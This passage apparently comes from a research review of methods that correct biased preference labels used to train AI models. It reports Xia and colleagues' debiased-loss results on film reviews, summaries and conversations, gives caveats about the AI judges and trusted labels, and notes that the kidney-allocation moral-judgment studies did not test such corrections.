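Unlike a correction based on a flip rate, this method can remove a bias that affects every quick answer in the same way, as long as the trusted answers don't share it. The answers people settle on when asked the same question repeatedly would still contain any bias they show every time, so removing that bias would require answers people gave after reflection.

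Xia and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, summaries and chatbot conversations. They used AI judges with deliberate biases, such as a preference for longer summaries, and trusted labels for 20% of the comparisons. The win rates were:

| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | Debiased loss | Trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
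| Conversations | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed about 30% to 55% of the gap to training on trusted labels alone. However, the trusted labels in all three tasks came from other AI models, not people, and those same models judged the win rates in the table. When a different model judged the conversations, the gain was 1.6 points, within the margin of error. With trusted labels for only 5% of the summaries, the gain was 2.4 points according to the original judge and 0.4 according to the other.

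None of these tests involved moral verdicts. The two kidney studies did, but both trained their models on participants' uncorrected answers, so neither can show whether correcting moral judgments brings a model closer to people's settled views. Keswani and colleagues suggest using Chowdhury and colleagues' robust loss for people whose answers vary at random, but they did not train a model with it.
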